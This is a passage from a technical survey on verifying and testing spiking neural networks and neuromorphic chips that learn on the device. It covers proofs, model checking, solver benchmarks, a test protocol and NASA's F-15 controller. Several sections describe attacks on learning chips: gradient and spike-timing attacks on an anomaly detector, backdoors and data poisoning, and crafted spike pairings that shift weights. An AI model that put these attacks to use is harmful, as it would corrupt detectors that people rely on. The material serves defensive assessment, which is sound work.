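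The noisy theorem also has an upper limit of n⁶ showings per concept. With enough showings, there is likely to be a run in which the same parts keep going missing by chance, and the network forgets them. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the limit is 10¹⁸ showings, so it has little practical importance, but the guarantee would eventually stop applying if learning never stopped.

Recognition takes place with learning switched off. Dabagia and colleagues allow learning to continue during classification only in the linear threshold case, if β is slightly larger. Neither paper proves that a network will keep its concepts while it learns from whatever inputs it receives in use.

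### From unreliable neurons to simple ones

Using a single neuron for each concept makes the proofs easier, but the concept would be lost if that neuron failed. *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) instead represents each concept with m neurons. Its learning theorem covers a fully connected network in which the m available neurons with the most input learn together, under a modified Hebbian rule that drives every weight to exactly 0 or 1.

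The proofs for such networks are complicated because they have to track failures and missing connections. In *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations*, Lynch (2025) simplifies them with a method from distributed computing. Lynch first proves that a simple network is correct, then that the detailed network behaves like the simple one wherever the specification requires.

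Suppose each concept has ten parts and 100 neurons, at most 10% of those neurons fail, and r₂ is 0.8. In the simple network, one reliable neuron represents each concept and fires when eight parts are present. In the detailed network, at least 90 working neurons represent each of those eight parts, so a working neuron one level up receives an input of at least 8 × 90 = 720 and fires if its threshold is 720. The same argument applies at every level, so a concept's working neurons in the detailed network fire whenever its neuron in the simple network does.

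The detailed network must also stay silent when it should, and Lynch proves this using a second simple network with a lower threshold. The first proof then covers only the cases where the neurons must fire, and the second only those where they must not. With a single simple network, the detailed network would have to match its response even in the middle range, where the specification allows either response.

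Unreliable components weaken the specification. With every connection present, seven parts give an input of at most 700, so the network can reliably reject seven parts and accept eight. If each neuron is guaranteed connections from only half of the 90 working neurons for each part, the threshold has to fall to 360. Some neurons may still have all their connections, so the network is then guaranteed to stay silent only for three parts or fewer, and its response to four to seven parts is unspecified.

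These abstraction proofs assume fixed weights and neurons that fail before the input arrives, so they don't cover how failures would affect learning. Covering the whole life of a device would also require a proof that the learned weights stay within the limits that the detailed network needs. A chip designer might use the same approach, proving a simple network correct and then showing that a version with rounded values and some faulty parts implements it. *A mathematical analysis of hierarchical Hopfield models* (2026) studies a related source of reliability, a memory that combines simple "strokes" into "concepts" and can retrieve a concept despite errors in some of its strokes.

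### A theorem for spike timing and a proof checked by computer

Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, prove a result for a form of STDP in which the size of each change is proportional to the weight. Several inputs drive one output neuron. The theorem tracks each input's share, the probability that it triggers the next output spike. On average, a share s changes in proportion to

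s · (s − the sum of all the squared shares)

If the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the sum of their squares is 0.34. On average, the largest share rises in proportion to 0.024, and each of the others falls in proportion to 0.012. The largest share therefore tends to keep growing until one input triggers every output spike. This average change is gradient descent on a loss function of the shares, so a tester can check whether learning reduces that loss, even though the rule was not designed around one.

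The theorem guarantees this outcome with a chosen probability if one share starts larger than the others and the learning rate is small enough. When all the weights start equal, the input that fires fastest wins. Otherwise, a slower input with a large starting weight can win, so a specification that requires the fastest input to win must also constrain the starting weights. The proof assumes that the inputs fire independently and that all weight changes take effect only at the next output spike.

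As with the assembly theorems, the constants are far from those used in practice. For the starting shares above, a guarantee of 90% would need a learning rate below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but Dexheimer and colleagues used 0.01 in their simulations.

People wrote and checked all of these proofs by hand. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) instead uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, to prove that Hebbian learning correctly stores patterns in a Hopfield network. A Hopfield network has symmetric connections and recalls a complete pattern from a partial or noisy one. Unlike automated checking of a single trained network, the theorem covers every network that meets its conditions.

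The work also exposed a condition missing from textbook statements of the convergence theorem. The network updates one neuron at a time, and it is guaranteed to settle only if the order of updates is fair, meaning that every neuron keeps getting updated. A hardware scheduler that kept skipping a neuron would violate this condition, even if the learning rule and the weights were correct. A similar formal proof of the assembly theorems would have to state when γα is at least 1, or use an argument that doesn't need that assumption.

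## Model checking and solvers applied to spiking networks

A computer checked Cipollina and colleagues' proof, but people had to devise it. To check one particular trained network, an engineer can often give a program the network and a specification, and the program will search for either a proof that the specification holds for every allowed input or an input that violates it.

The program needs only the weights, thresholds and wiring, not a loss function or a record of training, so it works the same way on a frozen network whether STDP or backpropagation trained it. Its main limit is the size of network it can handle, and this limit is much more severe when the network keeps learning during use.

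### Three ways to cover every input

Suppose a neuron must never fire twice within 5 ms, perhaps because it drives a motor that faster pulses would damage. A model checker treats the neuron as a machine that moves between states. It follows every possible move from the starting state and checks the requirement in each state it reaches. If it finds a violation, it returns the path that led to it as a counterexample.

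To use a constraint solver, the engineer writes equations for how the neuron's potential changes at each time step, adds a violation of the requirement (two spikes less than 5 ms apart), and has the solver search for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If none exist, the requirement holds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logic with arithmetic. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers handle linear equations in which some variables must be whole numbers.

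Bound propagation takes less computation but is less exact. It calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could take, one layer at a time. If a neuron with a threshold of 1 is certain to receive 0.8 and may receive another 0.4, its input lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so it may or may not fire. The bounds for the next layer have to cover both cases.

The bounds are often too wide because simple versions ignore common causes. Suppose two neurons copy the output of a third, whose output is uncertain, and one sends +1 to a target neuron while the other sends −1. The two effects always cancel, but the bounds still allow the target's input to be anything from −1 to 1. A property can therefore be true even if this method fails to prove it.

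### A neuron as a timed automaton

De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning*, turn each neuron into a timed automaton, a machine with a few states and a clock. The neuron spends T time units accumulating input, adding up the weights of the spikes that arrive in a total, a. It then updates its potential p to

a + ⌊λ · p⌋

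where λ is the leak factor and the brackets mean rounding down. If p has reached the threshold, the neuron fires, ignores all input for τ time units, and starts again with p at zero. Otherwise it returns to accumulating and keeps its potential.

Suppose T = 2, τ = 3, λ = 7/9, the threshold is 35, and one spike of weight 30 arrives in every accumulation period. At time 2 the potential is 30, so the neuron doesn't fire. At time 4 it is 30 + 23 = 53, so the neuron fires. It ignores input until time 7 and then has to accumulate for at least 2 units, so its next spike can't come before time 9, five units after the previous one. If one unit is 1 ms, this neuron meets the motor's requirement.

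De Maria and colleagues write the general property as

AG (spike → s ≥ T + τ)

Here s is a clock that measures the time since the previous spike, and AG means "in every state on every path". They prove the property by hand and also give a version for Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata. In that version, input spikes can arrive at any times at least one unit apart, so the check covers all such inputs.

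The clock s starts at zero when the model starts, so an early first spike would violate this formula even though no spike came before it. De Maria and colleagues avoid this by delaying the first input by T + τ.

They also show that the neuron fires periodically under constant input, and that it fires if enough spikes arrive in the same accumulation period. Other proofs show that it can't respond differently to an input that has gone on for a long time, or fire in rapid bursts, because it returns to the same starting state after every spike. De Maria and colleagues describe an extended automaton for each missing behaviour. Diehl and Cook's neurons would need an extension too, because their thresholds rise with every spike and the checker would have to track the thresholds as well.

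*Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* applies timed automata to the more complex Izhikevich neuron and verifies all 20 of its typical firing patterns. It also models two controllers, one of which makes a car follow another.

### Using counterexamples to adjust weights

De Maria and colleagues also use the model checker to find weights. The designer specifies when an output neuron should fire, and the checker tests the network. If the network fails, the counterexample shows whether the neuron missed a spike or fired when it should not have.

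If the neuron missed a spike, the algorithm raises all its incoming weights, which strengthens excitation and weakens inhibition. It then does the same for any excitatory neuron one step back that stayed silent, and lowers the incoming weights of any inhibitory neuron one step back that fired. It continues backwards until it reaches the inputs. For an unwanted spike, it makes the opposite corrections. The checker then tests the new weights, and the cycle repeats until the network passes.

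One example is a diamond-shaped network in which one neuron excites two others, which both excite an output neuron. All the weights start at 0.1. The output neuron has a threshold of 0.55 and loses half its potential in each accumulation period. Its potential can never exceed (0.1 + 0.1) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so it can't fire. The goal was a spike every 20 time units. After three checks every weight was 0.3, so two spikes arriving together add 0.6, enough to make the output neuron fire.

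A second version of the algorithm replaces the model checker with simulation and accepts the network after 100 spikes on time. On the same task it left the first weight at 0.2 and set the rest to 0.3, so different weights again produced the same behaviour. This result is weaker evidence than the model checker's, because the next spike could still be wrong after 100 correct ones.

The model-checking version also found weights that make a chosen neuron, out of four that inhibit one another, always win by time 70. Diehl and Cook's classifier uses a similar competition on a larger scale, but its winner has to change with the image, which would require a much longer specification.

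This way of setting weights is not a local learning rule, because the corrections depend on errors at the output. De Maria and colleagues contrast it with STDP for this reason. A tester could still apply the checking step to a network trained by STDP and use the counterexamples to choose further training inputs.

### What timing adds

An ordinary network calculates each unit's output once per input, while a spiking neuron either fires or stays silent at every time step. Fifty neurons running for 17 steps therefore produce 850 such outcomes, and an early one can affect many later ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, describes SMT solvers as inefficient even for ordinary networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, and reports that MILP solvers also have trouble scaling.

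*SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) showed that the SMT solver Z3 could check small spiking networks on MNIST and on Iris, a standard set of flower measurements. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) used a MILP solver on controllers converted from non-spiking networks. Each controller's output had to stay within the original network's output range, which the paper assumed to be safe.

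Running a converted controller for more time steps makes its output more accurate, but accuracy did not guarantee safety. The controller for a double pendulum met an error limit of 0.4 after three steps, yet some inputs could still push its output outside the safe range. With four steps, the solver established that no input could. In the main experiments, which used stricter error limits, a controller with 10 hidden neurons passed at 10 steps in 0.07 seconds, and the double-pendulum controller, which had 50, passed at six steps in 3.7 seconds.

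A single-pendulum controller, also with 50 hidden neurons, failed at every number of steps Gupta and colleagues tried, so they calculated how far its output could stray. This took 0.19 seconds with four steps, 68 seconds with 10, and about 72 minutes with 17. Diehl and Cook show each image for 350 ms, so even with steps as long as 1 ms, a solver would have to cover 350 steps for 6,400 excitatory neurons. The solver results also cover only a single output of each controller, not what happens to the pendulum over time.

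Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, tried to reduce the work of verification by changing how spikes represent an image. In rate coding, which Diehl and Cook used, a brighter pixel produces more spikes. Seong, Kim and Ko used temporal coding, in which each pixel produces one spike and brighter pixels spike earlier. The first output neuron to fire gives the answer. A network is robust on an image if no allowed change to the spikes changes the answer.

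They also wrote a direct search, which runs the network on every altered image without using a solver. The table gives average times on MNIST with five time steps, where each alteration moves one spike by one step or, in rate coding, adds or removes one spike.

| Method | 10 hidden neurons, robust | 10 hidden neurons, not robust | 20 hidden neurons, robust | 20 hidden neurons, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
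| Solver, rate coding | None found | 3,657 s | None found | 46,000 s |
| Solver, temporal coding | 2,660 s | 1,616 s | 17,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Direct search, temporal coding | 0.161 s | 0.089 s | 0.168 s | 0.001 s |

Seong and colleagues prove that temporal coding leaves exponentially fewer altered inputs for the solver to check, but the difference matters mainly when the allowed change is large. For a 784-pixel image, moving one spike by one step gives at most 1,568 altered images with temporal coding, compared with 3,920 with rate coding. On the MNIST images that were not robust, temporal coding made the solver only about two to five times faster. It helped more on Fashion-MNIST, where the solver ran out of time on 13 of 14 images with rate coding and on none with temporal coding.

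Most of the saving on MNIST came from replacing the solver with direct search, but direct search quickly becomes impractical as the allowed change grows. A total shift of two steps gives about 1.2 million altered images to check, and three steps give about 640 million. As printed, the algorithm tries only shifts that add up to exactly the limit, so a tester who allows up to two steps must also run it with a limit of one.

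For very small changes, direct search works even on large networks. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested a frozen classifier with 3.3 million parameters on all 725,070 ways of moving one unit of input by one 5 ms step in 100 recordings. The classifier's average accuracy under a randomly chosen change was 84.54%, slightly higher than its 84.00% on the unchanged recordings. But for 13 of the 84 recordings it had originally classified correctly, at least one change caused an error.

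Faster searches guided by surrogate gradients missed some of these 13 recordings, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Dikmen also found 531 classifications that changed with the order of the recordings in a batch, because the software let activity from one recording affect another. A proof based only on the network's intended equations would miss this fault.

### Bounds after S-IBP and S-CROWN

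In 2022, Liang and colleagues adapted bound propagation to spiking networks in two methods, S-IBP and S-CROWN, and used them to train more robust networks. S-IBP propagates intervals, while S-CROWN uses linear bounds, which preserve some of the relationship between a neuron's value and the input, so effects of the same input can partly cancel.

Later work has gone in different directions. The direct searches above give exact answers for small sets of changes. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead derives an approximate limit on how much a disturbance of size ε can affect the output:

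ε² · max ‖A‖²

The matrix A describes how the output responds to the input while the same neurons keep firing, and the maximum covers every firing pattern that the disturbance could produce. The limit depends mostly on neurons whose potentials are close to their thresholds. With a threshold of 1, a neuron at 0.95 spikes if its potential rises by 0.05, while a neuron at 0.5 needs a rise of 0.5. Keeping potentials away from thresholds therefore seems a useful aim for training, although the limit is approximate and so not a guarantee.

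### Networks that fire at random

Real neurons and some circuits are noisy, so the same input does not always produce the same spikes. A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that a property holds for such a network. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) applies PRISM, one such checker, to neurons whose chance of firing rises with their potential.

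PRISM took 45 ms to verify that every spike of a single neuron leads to a period of silence. For two neurons that inhibit each other, it took 372 ms to verify that, with probability 1, one eventually stops firing permanently while the other keeps firing. Verifying two properties of a three-neuron circuit took 9 ms and 1 ms.

The contracts in the title would state what a group of neurons guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. A tester could then verify small groups separately and combine the results, which might avoid much of the size problem. Yao and colleagues leave most of this to future work and so far write each property directly for PRISM.

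*A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) reduces the number of states by rounding. The tool converts each weight, originally between −100 and 100, to a whole number from −3 to 3, and scales the thresholds to match. The table gives the number of states each network could reach.

| Network | Original weights | Original weights, with refractory periods | Rounded weights |
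|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Chain of two | 23 | 246 | 11 |
| Chain of three | 275 | 13,180 | 28 |
| Chain of four | 6,917 | 362,289 | 88 |
| Diamond of five | 1,511 | Out of memory at 2 GB | 98 |

Zandian Jazi and colleagues calculate that rounding reduces the number of states by a factor of about 17 per neuron, or 89,500 for a chain of four, counting states the network never reaches. Counting only reachable states, rounding reduced the chain's total from 6,917 to 88, a factor of about 79. They estimate that, with refractory periods, rounding raises the longest chain they can verify from four neurons to eight.

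Rounding can also change the behaviour being verified. A neuron with a threshold of 80 should fire when it receives a spike of weight 80, but the rounded weight is 2 and the rounded threshold is 3, so it does not fire. Two spikes of weight 50 should not reach a threshold of 120, but after rounding they do. For a neuron with two inputs, the theorem guarantees the right response only if the total input is more than about 33 below the threshold or at least 67 above it. This problem does not arise with a chip like Podobas's, which stores weights in steps of 1/32, if the model uses the same steps.

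In a doctoral thesis on verifying neuronal circuits, Bahrami (2021) notes that in large case studies, model checkers often can't prove a property as generally as the tester wants.

### When the weights become part of the state

The network checks described so far treat the weights as constants, which add no states to the model. If learning stays on, the checker must also track every weight. Ten synapses with 16 possible levels each have 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible settings, which is about three million times the largest state count in Zandian Jazi and colleagues' table. STDP also needs traces of recent spikes. If the ten sending neurons and one receiving neuron each have a trace with 16 levels, the total rises to 16²¹, or about 2 × 10²⁵, before counting any membrane potentials.

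The network may reach only a small fraction of these states, and some model checkers can store large sets of states compactly, so the count alone doesn't make verification impossible. But no checker can decide, for every recurrent network with STDP, whether a given neuron will eventually fire. *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity* (2019) proves that such networks can simulate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, by storing its state in the strengths of their synapses, and no program can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually stops. This limit doesn't apply to a real chip, which has finitely many states, but there may still be far too many to search.

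Learning also makes the equations harder to solve. In a frozen network, weights are constant, so multiplying one by a spike keeps the equation linear. Under Podobas's soft-bounded rule, each weight update multiplies a trace by a term containing the current weight, and both vary. Linear solvers can't handle that product directly, so a tester would have to approximate it or use a slower non-linear method.

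No published work appears to verify a whole network with STDP switched on. The nearest attempt is probably *Modeling and Analyzing Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity with Linear Hybrid Automata* (Bey and Leue, 2011), which covers a single synapse. A hybrid automaton combines separate states with quantities that change continuously, here the weight and the traces. The sending and receiving neurons each fire 50 times a second on a fixed schedule, with 10 ms between one neuron's spike and the other's.

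Bey and Leue used the model checker PHAVer to check whether the weight could be 1 or more at or after 496 ms, and it found no such state. This is a formal proof about STDP in operation, but the property is easy to prove. The receiving neuron fires 25 times before 496 ms, and each spike adds at most 0.0046, so the weight could rise by no more than about 0.115. They also let a spike fall anywhere within a 6 ms window, and PHAVer calculated the whole range of weights that could result. For a more complex rule that multiplies changing quantities, they had to pause the search and do the multiplication in another program.

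Some properties of a learning network can be verified without tracking its weights. In De Maria and colleagues' model, the minimum gap of T + τ between spikes holds for any weights, so STDP could not violate it as long as T and τ stayed fixed. Other properties hold only over a range of weights. The output neuron in the diamond network can't fire while its two incoming weights add up to 0.275 or less, so a learning rule that capped each of them at 0.13 could never make it fire. Without such a cap, a runtime monitor could check the sum while the network learns.

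## Testing neuromorphic chips that learn on the device

Nobody appears to have formally verified a whole network while it learns through STDP, so engineers test learning chips by experiment. Podobas let the telemetry detector learn on the chip, then switched learning off before testing it. In another recent study, engineers repeatedly tested an object recogniser on Intel's Loihi 2 chip as it learned new classes. In a third, engineers attacked an anomaly detector on Akida, a commercial chip from BrainChip. None of these studies covers all four of a tester's questions: whether the chip follows the written rule, whether it meets a specification, whether the rule caused its behaviour, and whether that behaviour lasts while learning continues.

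### Switching learning off for the test

A "learn" bit sent with the training inputs opens the gate on the telemetry detector's STDP rule. The gate closes within about 10 ms after the bit stops arriving. Test inputs don't include the bit. The test comes closest to answering the first of the four questions, because the board's spikes exactly matched a simulation of its circuit.

Further tests on this chip would be quick. Training and evaluation together take 371,700 clock cycles, or 25 ms. The missing control, a run with STDP off from the start, would take about 14 ms.

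The chip is also easy to inspect. Its variables are stored in a single 38,024-bit chain of registers. A tester can shift the bits out, read them, and feed them back in before the chip resumes. A fixed mask disables all but 168 of the 1,008 trainable synapses, so the lasting result of learning is 168 small numbers.

If learning resumed, the neurons' labels could become wrong, because STDP can change what a neuron responds to without changing its label. Podobas labelled each neuron after training, and during the test 27 neurons stood for normal telemetry, 20 stood for anomalies and 9 never fired. If a "normal" neuron gradually came to respond to an anomalous pattern, its firing would count as evidence that the pattern was normal.

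### Testing after every new class

*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes CLP-SNN, a spiking network that learns to recognise objects from video. A conventional image network with fixed weights first turns each frame into 1,280 numbers. CLP-SNN compares these with stored examples called prototypes, each held in the incoming weights of one neuron. The neuron with the most similar prototype fires first and inhibits the others. If no neuron fires in time, an unused neuron stores the input as a new prototype.

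The full learning rule is

Δw = α · (r · x − |r| · y · w)

Here x is the input and y is its similarity to the prototype w. The feedback r is +1 if the winning neuron's prediction was correct, −1 if it was wrong, and 0 for every other neuron. The learning rate α falls as a neuron accumulates correct predictions. This is a three-factor rule with a decay term like the one in Oja's rule. A separate computer supplies r by comparing each prediction with the correct label, so the device needs labels for as long as it learns.

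Hajizada and colleagues also analysed whether the rule keeps each prototype's length near one. Their derivation first gave r in place of |r|. With r, each update multiplies any error in the squared length by about 1 − 2αry. If α is 0.1 and y is 0.8, a correct prediction shrinks the error to 84% of its size, but a wrong one increases it to 116%, so repeated mistakes could make a prototype grow without limit. With |r|, correct and wrong predictions both shrink the error to 84%. Each mistake also shortens the prototype by about 0.16 under this version, but later correct predictions restore its length.

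The chip does not yet run this rule in full. Current software limits let it write each prototype only once, so when a prediction is wrong, it stores the input as a new prototype instead of correcting the old one. The full rule has run only in simulation, so the hardware results cover adding prototypes but not adjusting existing ones.

In the first experiment, the network saw one short video from each of 40 classes, one class at a time. After each class, the researchers tested it on all the classes it had seen so far. In the second experiment, it saw 25 videos per class. Random guessing among all 40 classes would be right 2.5% of the time.

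| Method | Accuracy, 1 video per class | Accuracy, 25 videos per class |
|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN on Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% |
| CLP, the non-spiking original | 57.0% | 93.0% |
| Replay, which rehearses stored examples | 55.1% | 90.8% |
| Average of each class | 53.1% | 84.5% |

The last row shows that averaging the image network's output for each class gives 84.5%, so CLP-SNN's more elaborate learning adds only 5.5 points.

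Hajizada and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop from a class's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over classes. It was 0.13 for CLP-SNN and 0.65 for a network that simply kept training on new classes. The measure also includes accuracy lost because telling 40 classes apart is harder than telling five apart. Since old prototypes never change on the chip, CLP-SNN's drop in accuracy must come from newer prototypes winning inputs from older classes. A tester who checked only whether the old weights had changed would miss this drop.

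These repeated tests are direct evidence that the behaviour lasts while the chip learns, although only for 40 classes and carefully labelled videos. A software emulator also reproduced the chip's final accuracy to within 0.2 points, which is some evidence that the chip works as designed. This is weaker evidence than Podobas's spike-by-spike match, because two systems can make different mistakes and still have the same accuracy.

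### Attacking the detector on Akida

*Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (Kaczmarek, 2026) tested a detector that looks for faults in simulated sensor data from a lunar rover. The detector's basic version uses ordinary STDP to adapt online. An attack succeeds if it makes the detector classify an anomaly as normal.

One of the attacks uses a gradient, even though STDP doesn't compute one. The attacker only needs to know how each input affects the output when the weights are held fixed, as with a saliency map. A surrogate gradient can estimate this even though spikes are not differentiable.

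Suppose a neuron signals an anomaly by firing when its potential, 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂, exceeds 1. Both inputs are 1, so the potential is 1.1. The surrogate used earlier to estimate the influence of training inputs has a slope of about 2.04 at that potential, which gives gradients of 1.63 and 0.61 for the two inputs. Both gradients are positive, so the attacker lowers both inputs to try to stop the neuron from firing.

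Kaczmarek's main attack takes ten steps of 0.01. In this example, each step lowers the potential by 0.011, so it is 1.001 after nine steps and 0.99 after ten. The neuron then stops firing, and the anomaly passes as normal. The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate, because the attacker can test the attack on the real network.

The other attack shifts spikes randomly by up to 3 ms. Kaczmarek added three defences one after another. The first encodes each input as a set of probabilities over possible spike patterns. The second raises a neuron's threshold after it fires. The third slows learning at synapses whose recent updates have varied widely.

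| Defences | Gradient attacks that succeed | Timing attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| Input encoding | 45.9% | 35.0% |
| Input encoding and thresholds | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| All three | 18.7% | 25.1% |

The defences did not reduce performance on clean data, and the fully defended detector used about 6% less energy than the undefended one. The results partly show whether the detector meets a specification that limits missed anomalies under these attacks. The success rate does not include false alarms, so the results don't cover them.

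The gradient results probably overstate how well the defences work. A defence can make the surrogate gradient less useful to an attacker without making the network safer, and Kaczmarek does not describe adapting the attack to each defence. Only a formal robustness bound could rule out a better attack.

The results for stronger attacks are also puzzling. When Kaczmarek allowed each input to change by up to 0.15 instead of 0.1, the attack's success rate rose to 93.5% without defences and 35.4% with all three. But Kaczmarek reports using the same number and size of steps, and ten steps of 0.01 can't move an input more than 0.1 from its starting point. The rise makes sense only if the attack started from a random point near the original input, or if the settings differed from those reported.

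The paper measures wrong outputs but not damage to the learned weights. This is a serious omission, since Kaczmarek intends the third defence to prevent corruption during online learning. Adding that defence cut successful gradient attacks from 32.1% to 18.7%, which suggests that learning was on during the tests. If so, each attack may have changed the weights before the next one began. Switching learning off after the attacks and repeating the clean test would show whether they had done lasting damage to the detector.

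### Poisoned inputs and faulty memory

An attacker can also target what a device learns. In a backdoor attack, the network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. According to *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules* (2024), only two earlier studies had tested backdoors from poisoned data in spiking networks, and both used backpropagation-based training. The 2024 paper extends this work to supervised rules but not to unsupervised STDP. *BadSNN* (2026) creates a backdoor by varying the neurons' settings, without needing to alter the input data, so an audit of the training data alone could miss it.

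An attacker who controls some inputs can influence the weights, even though STDP has no labels to corrupt. Under the written rule for the telemetry chip, 23 pairs of spikes, each 3 ms apart and in the strengthening order, would raise a weight from 0.3 to about 0.6. An attacker could add a signal typical of anomalies to otherwise normal telemetry until the "normal" neurons responded to that signal too.

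CLP-SNN uses labels, and a single wrong one could cause a lasting error. If the chip correctly recognised a cup but the image was labelled "phone", the chip would treat its answer as a mistake and permanently store the image as a prototype of a phone. The next time a nearly identical image appeared, that prototype would probably be the closest match, and the chip would identify the cup as a phone.

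Hardware faults can also change weights without any attacker. *ReSpawn* (2021) attributes faults in the memory of spiking chips to manufacturing defects and to lowering the voltage to save energy. *SoftSNN* (2022) studies soft errors, which are temporary faults such as a flipped bit. It injects faults at random into the weight memory of an STDP network and finds that the loss of accuracy varies unpredictably with the pattern of faults, even for the same network and task. A tester should therefore run several fault patterns and report the worst result as well as the average.

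Further learning may repair some of this damage. *Astromorphic Self-Repair of Neuromorphic Hardware Systems* (2022) trained networks with STDP, then set randomly chosen weights to zero or let weights drift. It compared how well and how quickly ordinary STDP and two variants designed for self-repair restored accuracy.

Low precision can prevent such repairs. On the telemetry chip, one flipped bit could turn a weight of 0.3125 into 1.3125, above the intended maximum of 1. Both lines of the written rule would then lower the weight. But two spikes 3 ms apart would lower it by only about 0.008 or 0.013, depending on their order, and the chip stores weights in steps of 0.031. If the circuit rounds to the nearest step, it would round these changes to zero, so such pairs would never correct the fault.

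### What makes a learning chip hard to audit

A simulation that uses high-precision numbers can also overstate how well a rule will work on a low-precision chip. When Hajizada and colleagues simulated the full CLP-SNN rule with 8-bit weights, accuracy was 1.5 to 6.2 points lower than with high-precision numbers. After six correct predictions, α is 0.25, so a weight that needs to move by 0.02 changes by only 0.005, less than one 8-bit step of about 0.008. The Akida detector's weights have only four bits, or 16 levels.

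Podobas found a related problem with a chip that solves Sudoku puzzles. Small changes to the chip's settings could ruin its performance, and the settings had to be optimised again at the chip's precision. Testers should therefore use the chip itself, or a simulation that reproduces its arithmetic exactly.

Analogue circuits add device mismatch, where small manufacturing differences make supposedly identical neurons behave differently. In *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026) used DYNAP-SE, a chip with analogue neurons, and averaged ten physical neurons for each neuron in the network. If the differences are independent, this reduces a typical 20% variation to about 6%.

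*A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* (Saponati, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) introduced a learning rule that changes a weight in proportion to the input spikes and a feedback current representing the error, and tested the rule's tolerance of mismatch in software. In a later test on a real chip, an outside computer estimated the feedback current from the firing of other neurons, calculated the new weights, and rounded them to at most six bits. The chip classified 67% of test points correctly in a three-class task, compared with 63% in simulation. This similarity doesn't establish that the individual weight changes were correct, because the computer calculated them from an estimate of the current.

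The outside computer makes one part of an audit easier because it can record every weight change. Haag and colleagues hope to move the learning rule onto the chip, which would remove that record unless the designers added another way to read the weights. Licensing can also limit an audit. Hajizada and colleagues released their simulation code, but Intel's licence restricts access to the Loihi 2 version, so an independent auditor would need permission to repeat the hardware tests.

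After deployment, copies of the same chip start to differ because they receive different inputs. An auditor can reproduce a particular copy of a digital chip by starting from the same saved state and supplying the same inputs and random numbers. Hajizada and colleagues fixed the random seed so they could repeat a learning run exactly. On analogue chips, identical inputs may lead to different weights, and weights saved from one chip may work differently on another. Testing one copy therefore gives only weak evidence about the others.

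### A practical test protocol

A tester could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write a specification that limits both missed detections and false alarms. Save the chip's whole state, including weights, spike traces, thresholds, other neuron settings and random seeds.
2. Switch learning off and run a fixed set of test inputs. Read the weights before and after, because any change means that learning was still on.
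3. Switch learning on for a set number of inputs and record them. Then switch it off, save the state again and repeat the test.
4. Give one copy attacks or poisoned inputs while it learns, and give another the same number of clean inputs. Test both on clean data with learning off. The difference in their scores measures the damage to what they learned.
5. If a copy no longer meets the specification, restore the last saved state that passed.

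Comparing the results with another copy that never learns after deployment would show whether continued learning helps at all. NASA also compared learning on and off in flight software for an F-15. For hardware faults, the tester can repeat the fourth step with many different fault patterns.

Comparing individual answers between tests gives much more information than comparing only overall scores. With 529 test segments and an accuracy of 84.5%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a small decline in the score could be due to chance. A digital chip that starts from the same state and receives the same test spikes will give the same answers unless its weights have changed, so the tester can examine every answer that differs from the previous test. On an analogue chip, the tester first has to repeat the test several times without learning to see how much the answers normally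 vary.

A device that adapts to new conditions may do worse in the old ones, so a lower score on the original test set is not always a fault. The tester also needs recent labelled examples, and the specification should state how much of the original performance the device must keep. All test inputs must stay out of the learning data.

The tests can be quick to run. The 529 telemetry segments take about 3.5 ms on Podobas's chip. Loihi 2 takes 0.33 ms for each prediction and update, so 10,000 stored examples would take about 3.3 seconds, not counting the time to transfer the data.

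How often to test depends on how fast the weights can change. If 23 pairings can double a weight, a monthly test could detect a harmful change long after it happened. The device could instead count weight changes and trigger a test when the total reaches a limit. A runtime monitor could check its outputs between tests.

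## NASA's F-15 flight controller with a Hebbian learning network

In 2003 NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned during flight, partly by a Hebbian rule. The network was part of the Intelligent Flight Control System, a project to build a controller that could adjust to damage such as a jammed control surface. Nobody could test in advance everything the network might learn, so researchers also used the project to test runtime monitors.

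### How the system worked

A flight controller uses stability and control derivatives to predict how the aircraft will respond when a control surface moves. Each derivative is the change in a force or turning moment for a small change in another quantity. One of them, C_mα, is the change in the moment that pitches the nose up or down for each degree of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the controller has the wrong value for a derivative, it moves the control surfaces too much or too little.

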